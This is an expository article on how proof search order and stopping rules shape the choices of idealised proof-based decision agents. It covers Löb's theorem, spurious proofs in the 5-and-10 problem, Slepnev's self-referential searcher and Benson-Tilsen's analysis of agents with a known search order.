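# How the order in which an agent discovers facts can determine what it decides

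## What does it mean for a decision to depend on the order in which facts are found?

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on information, such as a person or a chess program. Most theories of choice describe what an agent should do given everything it knows, but not how it came to know it. Real agents, however, reach their conclusions one at a time and often act before they have looked at everything. Two agents with the same evidence and goals can therefore act differently because one found a certain fact earlier.

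An agent's discovery order is the order in which it acquires facts, proofs or intermediate conclusions. Researchers study its effects in two separate ways. Logicians and decision theorists analyze toy agents, small programs that exist mostly on paper and choose by searching for mathematical proofs. Experimenters shuffle the facts in a language model's prompt and count how often the answer changes. A theorem about a toy agent is certain, but it applies only to agents built that way, and nobody has built a language model that way. Toy agents are still easier to start with because we can inspect every step of their reasoning.

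### Facts, order and stopping rule

Programs that act on what they deduce are nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed an "advice taker" that would draw conclusions from a list of premises and carry out any conclusion that was a command. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The premises are that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, and that the man can walk within the home and drive within the county. The deduction ends in do(go(desk, car, walking)), which triggers the walk to the car as soon as it is deduced.

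The order in which a program works through its premises can affect what it does. If it obeys the first command it deduces, a different order may lead it to deduce a different command first. McCarthy saw an advantage in declarative sentences because their meaning depends much less on order than the meaning of commands does. That seems right, but it doesn't make the program's actions independent of order.

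*Deductive Reasoning Agents*, a chapter of Michael Wooldridge's *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, describes an agent with a database of facts about the world, a set of rules, and a list of actions. The agent goes down the list and returns the first action for which it can prove "do this". If it cannot prove this for any action, it goes down the list again and returns the first one it cannot prove to be forbidden. If the rules support two actions, the agent returns whichever comes first in the list.

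Suppose a travel program has to get its owner to the airport by noon. Its timetable shows a train that arrives at ten and a coach that arrives at eleven. Under its rules, any journey that arrives before noon achieves the goal, and the program chooses the first journey it proves will do so. The owner therefore goes by train if the program looks up trains first, and by coach if it looks up coaches first. The timetable, the rules and the set of statements the program could prove are the same in both cases.

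Three things went into that choice:

- the facts the agent could find, meaning everything that follows from its database and rules;
- the discovery order;
- the stopping rule, which says when the agent ends its search and acts on what it has found.

A different stopping rule can make the order irrelevant. If the program checks every journey and then takes the cheapest, with ties going to the first in the alphabet, it picks the same journey however it shuffles the timetable. If it searches for one second and takes the cheapest journey found so far, the order matters only when time runs out before it finds the cheapest one. The program can check every journey because a timetable is finite, but an agent that reasons mathematically faces infinitely many provable statements and has to stop before checking them all.

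### Proofs, Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a precise language, where each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a proof. The usual system in this field is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the natural numbers with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. PA can be used to reason about agents because logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, which turns "this program outputs 2" and "there is a proof of S" into claims about numbers. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Prov(S) means that some number codes a correct PA proof of S.

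Provability and truth are different. A system is sound if it proves only true statements, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. Some true statements may also be unprovable. Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence that in effect reads "PA does not prove this sentence", and if PA is sound, that sentence is true and PA cannot prove it. Work on proof-searching agents generally assumes that PA is sound.

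A program can search for a proof of S by checking all possible proofs, shortest first. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise the search runs forever, and the program has no general way to tell which case it is in. Theorists often avoid this problem by giving the agent a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly reports whether a given statement has a proof, which no ordinary computer could do for PA. They can then study what an agent would conclude without considering how long it would take. The order of the search can still matter, however, because the agent queries the oracle about one statement at a time and may stop at the first yes.

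One theorem about provability matters more than any other here. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result, now called Löb's theorem:

> If PA proves "if S is provable, then S", then PA proves S.

Given that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, the statement "if S is provable in PA, then S" is true for every sentence S, but Löb showed that PA proves this statement only when it also proves S.

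The proof uses a self-referring sentence B that amounts to "if B is provable, then S". Suppose B has a proof. That proof can be checked within PA, so PA also proves "B is provable", and combining this with B gives a proof of S. By the theorem's assumption, if S is provable then S holds. This whole argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves "if B is provable, then S", which is B. PA therefore also proves "B is provable", and S follows.

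Whether 17 is prime doesn't depend on whether anyone proves it, but when an agent acts on proofs, some statements about its behaviour become true if it finds a proof of them. For such a statement S, the agent's code may be enough to prove "if S is provable, then S". S then follows by Löb's theorem, without further evidence.

### An agent that decides by proof

Interest in such agents came from updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposal about how an algorithm should choose when other parts of the world may contain copies or predictions of it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code. Choosing an output then has logical consequences. Every program that calls the algorithm receives that output, and so does every program that calls another routine that always computes the same thing. For instance,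 an algorithm playing a game against its exact copy should not treat the copy's move as independent of its own.

Dai left an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" to work out these consequences, and proof search was a natural way to fill the gap. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that proof search is also practical, because nobody has to mark where the agent and its copies are in the world. A proof about the outcome identifies them implicitly.

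The basic proof-based agent appears in Slepnev (2010), *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. A program world() calls a program agent() and returns a payoff, and agent() has the source code of both. The agent searches through all proofs up to a set length for theorems of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". When the search is over, it returns the action a paired with the largest u it has found.

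Slepnev tried the design on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts 1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will also take a second box containing 1,000. In the code, the prediction is another call to agent(). Two theorems follow easily from the text of world() alone: taking only the closed box implies a payoff of 1,000,000, and taking both implies 1,000. The agent finds these theorems, compares the payoffs, and takes only the closed box.

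The "if" in these theorems is the material conditional, so "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. When P is false, the conditional is true whatever Q is. For example, "if 7 is even, then the payoff is a trillion" is true. The agent is a deterministic program that returns exactly one action, so every conditional about an action it does not take has a false premise and is true for any payoff.

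Slepnev answers that the conditional the agent acts on is an exception, because the agent makes its premise true by returning the action. If PA is sound, the agent therefore gets the payoff stated in that theorem. This guarantee does not cover the rejected actions. A commenter under the post gave the example of an agent that finds "action 1 implies 5" and "action 2 implies 1,000". The agent will receive 1,000, but the argument does not establish that action 1 would have brought 5.

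The agent acts on what PA proves, so a statement causes no problem merely by being true. The problem arises when PA proves that some program will not take action a. PA then also proves "if it takes a, the payoff is u" for every u, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Soares and Fallenstein give a small example in which the search order determines the answer. Their procedure goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, and for each payoff it goes through the actions, returning the first one that Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves to imply that payoff. They apply it to a program that always outputs Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA easily proves that this program does not output Med, and hence that if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3. Although PA proves the same theorems whatever the search order, the procedure returns Med as the best available action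 if it tries Med before High, and returns High, the correct answer, if it tries High first.

### Selection effects and self-fulfilling effects

The travel program and the program that always outputs Low both illustrate a selection effect, in which the order of discovery determines which facts the agent acts on but doesn't change the facts themselves. In the second case, the procedure is judging a program other than itself. The procedure's search order is not part of that program, so changing the order cannot change any theorem about the program.

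For an agent that reasons about its own code, however, the search order can have a self-fulfilling effect, because changing the order can change what is true or provable about the agent. Nesov (2010) stresses in *Controlling Constant Programs* that the agent in these models controls programs without parameters, whose text already fixes their output. The search order is part of the agent's code, so swapping two entries produces a new program, which may find a different proof first and so return a different action. The conditionals it searches for are about that action, and PA can reason about the code, so the new order may also change which conditionals are provable.

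Suppose F is the set of provable facts the agent could use, o is the order in which it finds them, and s is its stopping rule. In a selection effect, the decision is D(F, o, s), and F stays fixed while o varies. In a self-fulfilling effect, F itself depends on the agent's program, so the decision is D(F(o, s), o, s), and the order can affect it both directly and through F.

The order in which the travel program looks things up also changes a fact about the program itself: "this program takes the coach" is true if it looks up coaches first and false if it looks up trains first. But the program doesn't use statements about what it will do. It uses a timetable, which is the same in either case. The effect becomes self-fulfilling only when the agent reasons from the statements that change.

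Not every change of order has such an effect. In Newcomb's problem, the two sensible theorems follow from the text of world() alone, so they remain provable for any agent, whatever its search order. But reordering can introduce rival theorems that assign different payoffs to the same actions.

The decision also depends on when the agent stops searching. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) objects that the length limit in the earlier design is an arbitrary constant that can't be derived from the world program. But an agent that searches without a limit might find a "silly" conditional before the serious one and stop there. Acting on the silly conditional leads the agent to take an action other than the one in its premise, which makes the premise false and the conditional therefore true.

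This can happen even when every proof is valid. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) uses Löb's theorem to show how an agent that accepts a valid proof from a separate search routine can end up with 5 when 10 was available. He adds that a designer could build such a routine by accident, for instance by having it look first at the actions likely to have shorter proofs. In the timetable example, a search order like that would at worst make the owner's journey slightly slower.

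In the discussion under the 2011 post, one participant observed that a proof of correct behaviour for agents without an oracle would have to rely on "the intimate details of the proof enumeration order", and that no one knew how to talk about these formally. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, made the problem tractable by choosing an especially simple order. His agent has a provability oracle and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs. It goes down each list asking whether PA proves that the action implies that payoff, and stores the first payoff for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. With the oracle, the agent finds out that a proof exists whenever one does, so the only order left is the order of the questions, which is written in the agent's code, where PA can prove things about it.

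## How can a valid proof lead an agent to the worse action?

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It can read all of its own code and the code of the world program, which pays 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent should take the ten, but some proof-based agents take the five, even though every proof they rely on is valid.

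Spurious proofs can lead an agent to the worse action. A spurious proof is a valid proof of a statement "if I do a, the payoff is u" that is true only because the agent will not do a. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs threaten updateless decision theory.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reduces the problem to a much simpler rule, under which an agent takes five dollars if PA proves that it will and takes ten otherwise. The rule is part of the agent's code, so PA proves "if it is provable that the agent takes the five, then the agent takes the five". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes the five, so the agent does, whatever the payoffs are. Nobody would write this rule on purpose, but an agent that compares payoffs can end up following it.

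### The derivation, line by line

Benson-Tilsen shows how this happens to an agent that looks for one conditional per action and takes the action with the highest payoff. Write A = 5 for "the agent takes the five", U = 5 for "the payoff is 5", and so on. PA proves each of these lines, given the right search order:

1. A = 5 → U = 5
2. Prov(A = 5 → U = 5)
3. (∗) The agent finds the proof of A = 5 → U = 5
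4. Prov(A = 5) → Prov(A = 5)
5. Prov(A = 5) → Prov(A ≠ 10)
6. Prov(A = 5) → Prov(A = 10 → U = 0)
7. (∗) Prov(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of A = 10 → U = 0
8. Prov(A = 5) → A = 5
9. A = 5

Line 1 comes from the world program, and line 2 holds because PA can check the proof of line 1. Line 4 is trivial and only introduces the assumption that PA proves A = 5. Under that assumption, PA also proves that the agent does not take the ten, because it takes only one bill (line 5). PA therefore proves every conditional about taking the ten, including the one with a payoff of 0 (line 6). An agent that has found "the five pays 5" and "the ten pays 0" takes the five (line 8). Line 8 has the form Löb's theorem requires, so line 9 follows.

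The two starred lines go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof". Line 6 could have used any other payoff instead of 0. The sensible conditional, A = 10 → U = 10, is also provable, and an agent that found it first would record 10 for the ten and take it. Line 7 therefore works only if PA can prove from the agent's code that the proof with 0 comes before any proof with another payoff. Line 3 requires the same kind of proof about the five. Benson-Tilsen points out that the starred steps can't always be available, since the same argument with the five and the ten swapped would then prove A = 10, making PA inconsistent.

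Benson-Tilsen's agent with a provability oracle shows this dependence. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and stores the first one that PA proves will follow from the action. Suppose the list for the five begins with 5. If the list for the ten begins with 0, both starred lines hold and the agent takes the five. If the list for the ten begins with 10, the oracle answers yes to the first question, because A = 10 → U = 10 follows from the world program alone, so the agent stores 10 and takes the ten. The conditional A = 10 → U = 0, which was a theorem under the other list, is now false, so PA, being sound, does not prove it. The effect is self-fulfilling, and Benson-Tilsen derives a general formula for the action from such lists.

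The agent that takes the five also gets no sign that anything is wrong. It expected 5 and received 5, and it never sees what it would have received by taking the ten. More thinking doesn't help, because the conditional it relied on is true.

### A default action instead of an order

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent that takes the five regardless of the order in which it searches for proofs. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five the payoff is x, and if I take the ten the payoff is y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

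Let P be the joint statement with x = 5 and y = 0. If P is provable, a long enough search finds a proof and the agent takes the five. P is then true, because taking the five yields 5 and the half about the ten has a false premise. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. PA doesn't need to prove which proof comes first, because every proof the search accepts leads to the same action. The sensible joint statement, with x = 5 and y = 10, is also provable, but the search skips it because x is smaller than y.

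The same argument does not work for the ten. A reader suggested that it should in a comment on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the same material, and another commenter, Eigil Rischel, worked out why it fails. The agent only has to find a proof that the five is better to take the five, but to take the ten it must not find such a proof. PA cannot rule out that one exists, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

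Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the ten the default. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what the actions pay and then take the better action. They write that this agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. In the comments, Demski adds that people who build theorem provers usually think of the proofs as a fixed collection to search, and don't ask whether the search order affects which theorems are true. They could therefore easily pick a prover that happens to favour the five.

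### Slepnev's searcher Q

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which Slepnev posted under the name cousin_it, contains a complete construction. The agent receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem in its own way. The world program gives a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. "Action a is best" means that if the agent takes a, the payoff is u, and if it does not take a, the payoff is at most u. Commenters call a statement of this form a moral argument.

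The proof has to describe what the agent does when given that same proof. It can't quote itself in full, because the quotation alone would be as long as the whole proof. Slepnev solves this by giving the agent the output of a program Q, so the proof can refer to itself using Q's source code, which is short.

Q looks for a proof of a single statement, X:

> If the agent takes action 1 when given Q's output, the payoff is 5; otherwise, the payoff is at most 5.

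It goes through possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof. X and Q refer to each other, which programmers can arrange with a standard technique called quining.

If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and the world program returns 5. The first half of X is then true because action 1 returned 5, and the second half is true because its premise, that the agent does not take action 1, is false. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning from the code, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore returns a proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 and receives 5.

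The second half of X is only a material conditional and doesn't describe what would have happened if the agent had taken action 2. So PA has not proved anything false, even though action 2 would have yielded 10.

The same construction works for actions other than action 1, and Slepnev concludes that valid arguments can make such an agent choose arbitrary actions. The only constraint on Q is that any payoff it gives for the action the agent takes must be correct.

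In the comments, Nesov argues that Q is dangerous because it accepts only a spurious moral argument, ignoring natural ones, while the agent acts on whatever Q returns. An ordinary proof search would accept any proof. He calls Q's selectiveness "motivated skepticism", and it is enough to make the preferred proof exist.

The agent would still take action 1 if Q checked proofs in a different order, as long as Q eventually reached every proof. Q stops only at a proof of the statement it is looking for, so if such a proof exists, Q finds it. Benson-Tilsen's agent might stop at a different conditional, so the same inference requires a known order.

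Q is also very slow, because its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Slepnev asked whether a program could build the self-referential proof directly, perhaps from the steps of Löb's theorem. A commenter, gRR, sketched one, but nobody in the discussion worked it out in full.

### When the natural proof is long

Few people would build Q deliberately, but a designer could get a similar searcher by accident. To illustrate this, Slepnev imagines adding a long, complicated computation to the branch of the world program that pays 10, just before it returns. The natural proof that action 2 is best becomes longer because it has to include this computation. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about as long as before, because it only has to show that the agent takes action 1, and doesn't have to derive what the other branch returns.

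Searching first where proofs are likely to be short is a sensible way to save time, but here it could make the search routine find the spurious proof first. How hard an action's payoff is to compute is unrelated to how good the action is.

Slepnev also considers a variant in which the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then the better choice, but the agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof. It would be acting correctly for a bad reason, and a test of its choices alone would not reveal the problem.

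Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about agents that search short proofs first. In the plain 5-and-10 problem, such an agent takes the ten because both sensible conditionals have very short proofs. If we replace the world program with one that provably behaves the same but is harder to predict, the sensible proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly change. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the shortest proof will then be spurious.

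### Can a plain search by length be trapped?

Slepnev's argument shows that the spurious proof can be the shorter one when something like Q is searching for it. It is less clear what happens to an agent that lists all proofs by length, without searching for a particular one, and acts on the first moral argument it finds. The commenter orthonormal asked whether someone could write a world program that guarantees a particular spurious proof comes up first, and Slepnev replied that he didn't know.

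gRR made several attempts. The first used a world program that itself searches for a short proof of the moral argument for action 1, pays 5 for action 1 if it finds one, and otherwise pays 10 for action 2. Slepnev asked why the moral argument should be provable at all. Löb's theorem needs "if it is provable, then it is true", and this isn't apparent from the code, because the agent could find a different proof earlier and act on that. It is the same gap that Benson-Tilsen later marked with stars.

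gRR then changed the world program so that it falsifies any rival. If it finds a proof of some other moral argument first, it pays an amount that makes that argument false. The agent therefore could not find a rival first, gRR reasoned, because the proof system would then have proved a falsehood. Slepnev objected that the agent cannot assume its proof system is sound, because it would then be assuming consistency too. gRR tried to avoid this by treating the inconsistent case separately, but Slepnev found a step that didn't follow, and gRR conceded two errors. The proof, Slepnev thought, was "missing a compelling internal idea".

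In another version, the world program finishes its search for the chosen argument before considering any other. The Löbian step now works, but gRR noticed that the problem has changed. Whichever agent is playing, the world program always finds its proof and then gives a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 0 for any other action. A payoff of 10 is no longer possible, so taking action 1 is correct.

gRR's remaining attempt let the world program reason in a stronger theory, PA plus the statement that PA is consistent. One line of the proof assumed that if a moral argument for action 1 holds, none can hold for another action. Slepnev gave a counterexample. If the agent takes action 2 and receives 0, then "action 2 pays 0, and anything else pays at most 0" is true. But "action 1 pays 1, and anything else pays less than 1" is true as well, since the agent doesn't take action 1. The discussion contains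 no reply to this.

Using PA to check every shorter proof and confirm that none supports a rival would not normally fill the gap. The check would be far longer than the proof it was meant to protect, so that proof would no longer come first. Demski and Garrabrant's remark about hard-to-predict worlds suggests that the answer to orthonormal's question is yes, but they make it in an informal survey and don't derive it. It seems plausible to me only as a conjecture until someone shows how PA could prove which proof comes first.

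### Is the order to blame, or the conditional?

The worse action may result from the search order, which let the agent reach the wrong conditional first, or from the decision to read a material conditional as a claim about what would happen.

Changing the order can be enough to prevent the bad choice, which is evidence that the order causes it. When the list for the ten begins with 10, Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the ten, even though it still uses material conditionals. Other search rules, such as the chicken rule, also avoid the bad choice while keeping the material conditional.

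The case against the conditional is stronger because the failure can occur even when order doesn't matter. Q misleads the agent regardless of the order in which it checks proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that asks only one question, so it has no questions to reorder. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and takes action 2 otherwise.

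PA is consistent, so action 1 ought to be worth 10. Yet PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0". The argument runs as follows:

- Suppose the agent takes action 1 and the payoff is not 0. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise the payoff would be 0.
- The agent takes action 1 only if its proof search succeeds, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
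- A consistent PA that proves both of these cannot also prove that action 1 pays 0. So the supposition is consistent with PA.
- PA together with the supposition has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so PA refutes the supposition.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. This happens partly because PA cannot prove its own consistency, and no choice of conditional would change that. But the post attributes the oddity of the proved conditional to the second step, an inference backwards from the action to the success of the search that caused it. The inference is valid, but nobody would work out the consequences of an action that way.

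The example was meant as a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture that when "if φ, then ψ" has a much shorter proof than "if φ, then not ψ", ψ is a genuine consequence of φ. If that were right, an agent could find the trustworthy conditionals by looking at short proofs first. But when the length of the agent's search is limited, PA has a short proof that action 1 yields 0 and only long proofs that it yields 10. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed an amended criterion, which also has a counterexample.

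Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, attributes the problem more narrowly to comparing the chosen action with actions the agent does not take. An agent that only needs to prove that its action achieves a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7, relies on a single conditional, "if I take this action, I achieve the goal", whose premise is true when the agent acts. In the 5-and-10 problem, that agent takes the ten. If the goal were a payoff of at least 4, either bill would meet it and the agent would take whichever it proved sufficient first, which is only a selection effect. The problem returns for what Fallenstein calls a "meliorizer", an agent that abandons its fallback action only for something provably better. If the fallback is the ten, a spurious proof that the ten pays 1 can lead the agent to take the five.

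A bad order is one of several things that can give priority to a spurious conditional, along with a default action or a searcher with a fixed target. The agent can then choose the worse action, because a conditional about an action it rejects may be true regardless of what that action would have yielded.

Finding a better conditional is difficult. Conditional probability, the usual alternative, has a related defect. If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, the probability of any payoff given that it takes the ten is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein note that people seem able to reason about impossible suppositions. We can imagine how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, and that reasoning would still seem sound after a proof that they differ. Formal logic does not distinguish between impossible suppositions in this way.

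Benson-Tilsen mentions a way to get correct payoffs in his own setting. The agent could ask what payoff the world program gives *any* program that takes the ten, instead of what follows if this particular agent takes it. Some programs do take the ten, so the premise is no longer impossible. He keeps the original question because he wants to understand agents that can use deduction to recognise copies of themselves. Swapping in another program changes only the part of the world marked as the agent, and a copy elsewhere in the code would act as before.

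## Can the agent's action be calculated from its search order?

The action of the agent in Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* can be calculated from its search order. Nobody can run this agent, because it uses a provability oracle, but a few comparisons between numbers show which action it takes. The comparisons use only two numbers for each action, the payoff it really brings and the first payoff on the agent's list for it, so the rest of the list makes no difference.

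The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released the paper in October 2014. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, limits the result to a special case in which the search order is simple and known to the agent.

### The world and the agent

The agent chooses one of finitely many actions, numbered from 1 to n, and the world program then returns a payoff. Write u(i) for the payoff that action i brings. The world has to meet two conditions:

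- The payoff depends only on the action. Two agents that take the same action get the same payoff, however they arrived at it.
- The world is transparent, which means that for every action i, PA proves "if the agent takes i, the payoff is u(i)".

The simplest such world is a table with one payoff for each action. Newcomb's problem also qualifies, because its payoff depends only on the agent's action and both conditionals follow from the text of the world program.

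For each action, the agent has a list of all the possible payoffs in some order. The list can be infinite. The agent checks each list in order with the oracle, stores the first payoff that gets a yes, and takes the action with the highest stored payoff. If several actions tie, it takes the highest-numbered one.

Every search ends, even on an infinite list, because the true payoff u(i) is somewhere on the list and transparency guarantees a yes when the agent reaches it. The tie rule determines the outcome in several of the cases below.

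### Why two numbers per action are enough

Write f(i) for the first payoff on the list for action i. The agent always stores either f(i) or u(i).

Suppose the oracle would say yes to some wrong payoff w on the list for action i. PA then proves that taking i leads to w, and by transparency it also proves that taking i leads to u(i). Since w and u(i) differ, PA proves that the agent does not take i. Every conditional about i is then provable, including the one about f(i). The agent asks about f(i) first, gets a yes, and never reaches the rest of the list.

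So the agent stores f(i) if PA proves that it will not take i, and stores u(i) otherwise. The agent does the same thing whether the list for the ten-dollar bill is 0, 5, 10 or 0, 10, 5.

PA can also carry out this argument, so for each action it proves that the stored payoff is one of these two numbers, though it may not be able to prove which. The proof below relies on this because it applies Löb's theorem to statements about what the agent stores.

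### Above, dominates and safe

The agent compares payoffs with its tie rule in mind, so the definitions have to do the same. Say that a payoff for one action *beats* a payoff for another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and its action has the higher number. Benson-Tilsen then defines three relations:

- Action a is *above* action b if u(a) beats u(b). Otherwise it is below b.
- Action a *dominates* action b if u(a) and f(a) both beat f(b).
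- Action a is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

"Above" ranks the actions by their actual utility. Domination describes what would happen if PA proved that the agent does not take b. The agent would then store f(b) for b and either u(a) or f(a) for a. If a dominates b, both u(a) and f(a) are greater than f(b), so the agent would not choose b.

This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that the agent does not take b, then the agent does not take b". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent does not take b, and since PA is sound, this is true. One action can therefore rule out another just because of where their lists begin, even if the second action has far higher utility.

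### The agent takes the only safe action

Let k be the action the agent takes. We have just seen that no action dominates k, so we only need to show that k dominates every action above it.

Let i be an action above k. PA is sound and the agent takes k, so PA proves only the true conditional about k, and the agent stores u(k). It cannot have stored u(i), because u(i) beats u(k) and the agent would have taken i. It must therefore have stored f(i), and since it took k, u(k) must beat f(i), which is half of the condition for k to dominate i.

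For the other half, suppose that f(i) beats f(k). The oracle returned yes for f(i), so a proof of that conditional exists. This proof can be checked in PA, so PA proves that the agent stores f(i) for i. PA also proves that if it is provable that the agent does not take k, then the agent stores f(k) for k and, since f(i) beats f(k), does not take k. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take k. But the agent does take k, which contradicts soundness. So f(k) beats f(i), and k dominates i.

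The agent's action is therefore safe, and no other action is. If k is safe, all actions above k are unsafe, because k is below them and dominates them. All actions below k are also unsafe, because they would have to dominate k to be safe, and none of them does. The agent always takes some action, so it takes the one safe action.

### Finding the action in a single pass

We can find the safe action in one pass, without testing every action for safety. Say that a *defeats* b if a dominates b, or if a is above b and b does not dominate a. Of any two actions, exactly one defeats the other. Benson-Tilsen shows that defeat is transitive, meaning that if a defeats b and b defeats c, then a defeats c. We compare action 1 with action 2, keep whichever defeats the other, compare that with action 3, and so on. The action left after the final comparison is the safe one.

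Here is an example with three actions:

| Action | True payoff u | First payoff on its list f | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Action 2 is above action 1, since 8 is more than 3. But action 1 dominates action 2, because 3 and 4 are both more than 2, so the agent keeps action 1. Action 3 is next, and it is also above action 1. Action 1 doesn't dominate action 3, because 3 is not more than 5, so action 3 replaces it. The agent takes action 3 and gets 6, although action 2 would have given it 8.

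The last column gives the same answer faster. The paper doesn't put it this way, but its definitions imply that the agent takes the action for which the smaller of f and u is largest, with ties going to the higher number.

To see why, take two actions a and b, with a above b, so that u(a) is greater than u(b). Action b defeats a only by dominating it, which means that the smaller of f(b) and u(b) is greater than f(a). If f(a) is no more than u(a), then f(a) is the smaller number for a, so the rule makes the same comparison. If f(a) is more than u(a), it is also more than u(b), so b can't dominate a. The smaller number for a is then u(a), which is greater than the smaller number for b, so the rule also picks a. Defeat is transitive because the rule ranks actions by one number each.

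The first payoff on an action's list is in effect a cap on how highly the agent can value that action. Listing a payoff that is too low can harm the decision, because PA may then be able to prove that the agent rejects the action, and if it does, the agent stores the low payoff. Listing one that is too high does not harm the decision, because the agent stores a payoff above the true one only if PA has proved that the agent will not take the action. Since PA is sound, the inflated payoff cannot lead the agent to take it.

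### The nine ways to search for 5 and 10

In the 5-and-10 problem, action 1 is taking the five, action 2 is taking the ten, and the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10. Each list can begin with any of these payoffs, so there are nine pairs (f(1), f(2)). The table shows what the agent receives for each pair, first in the usual problem and then with the two payoffs swapped. Each action could pay 0, 5 or 10, so there are also nine possible worlds, and the last column gives the number in which the agent receives less than the best available payoff.

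| (f(1), f(2)) | Action 1 pays 5, action 2 pays 10 | Action 1 pays 10, action 2 pays 5 | Worlds with a worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 | **5** | 3 |
| (0, 5) | 10 | **5** | 3 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | **5** | 3 |
| (5, 0) | **5** | 10 | 1 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | **5** | 1 |
| (5, 10) | 10 | **5** | 1 |
| (10, 0) | **5** | 10 | 1 |
| (10, 5) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the usual problem, the agent takes the five for (5, 0) and (10, 0) and for no other pair. Taking the ten is above taking the five, so the agent takes the five only if the five dominates the ten. This requires both 5 and f(1) to be strictly greater than f(2), because ties go to the ten. So f(2) must be 0, and f(1) must be 5 or 10.

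The pair (5, 0) is the case behind the 5-and-10 derivation, where both lists begin with the payoff that the proof needs. The pair (10, 0) fails as well, even though the list for the five begins with a payoff that the five does not bring. PA can reason like this:

1. Suppose it is provable that the agent does not take the ten.
2. Then "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 0" is provable, and the agent stores 0 for the ten.
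3. For the five, the agent stores 10 or 5, and both are more than 0.
4. So the agent takes the five, and does not take the ten.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the ten. The agent takes the five, which makes the conditional "if the agent takes the five, the payoff is 10" false. PA therefore doesn't prove that conditional, and the agent stores the correct payoff, 5.

If the list for the five begins with 0 instead, the pair is (0, 0) and the agent takes the ten. The list for the ten is as bad as before, but step 3 no longer works, because the agent might store 0 for the five and ties go to the ten. A mirror image of the argument works instead:

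1. Suppose it is provable that the agent does not take the five.
2. Then the agent stores 0 for the five.
3. For the ten, it stores 0 or 10. Either is enough, since the ten wins a tie at 0.
4. So the agent takes the ten, and does not take the five.

PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the five, and the agent takes the ten. It gets the best payoff because the errors from its two bad lists cancel out, even though a spurious proof led it to store a payoff of 0 for the five. In terms of the cap, both actions are worth 0 to this agent, so the tie rule determines its choice.

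If action 1 instead pays 10 and action 2 pays 5, both pairs that failed now succeed, and five others fail. Action 1 is now better, but the agent misses it if action 2 dominates it, which requires 5 and f(2) each to be at least f(1). Equality is enough this time because action 2 wins ties. If f(1) is 0, f(2) can have any value, which gives three pairs. If f(1) is 5, f(2) can be 5 or 10, which gives two more.

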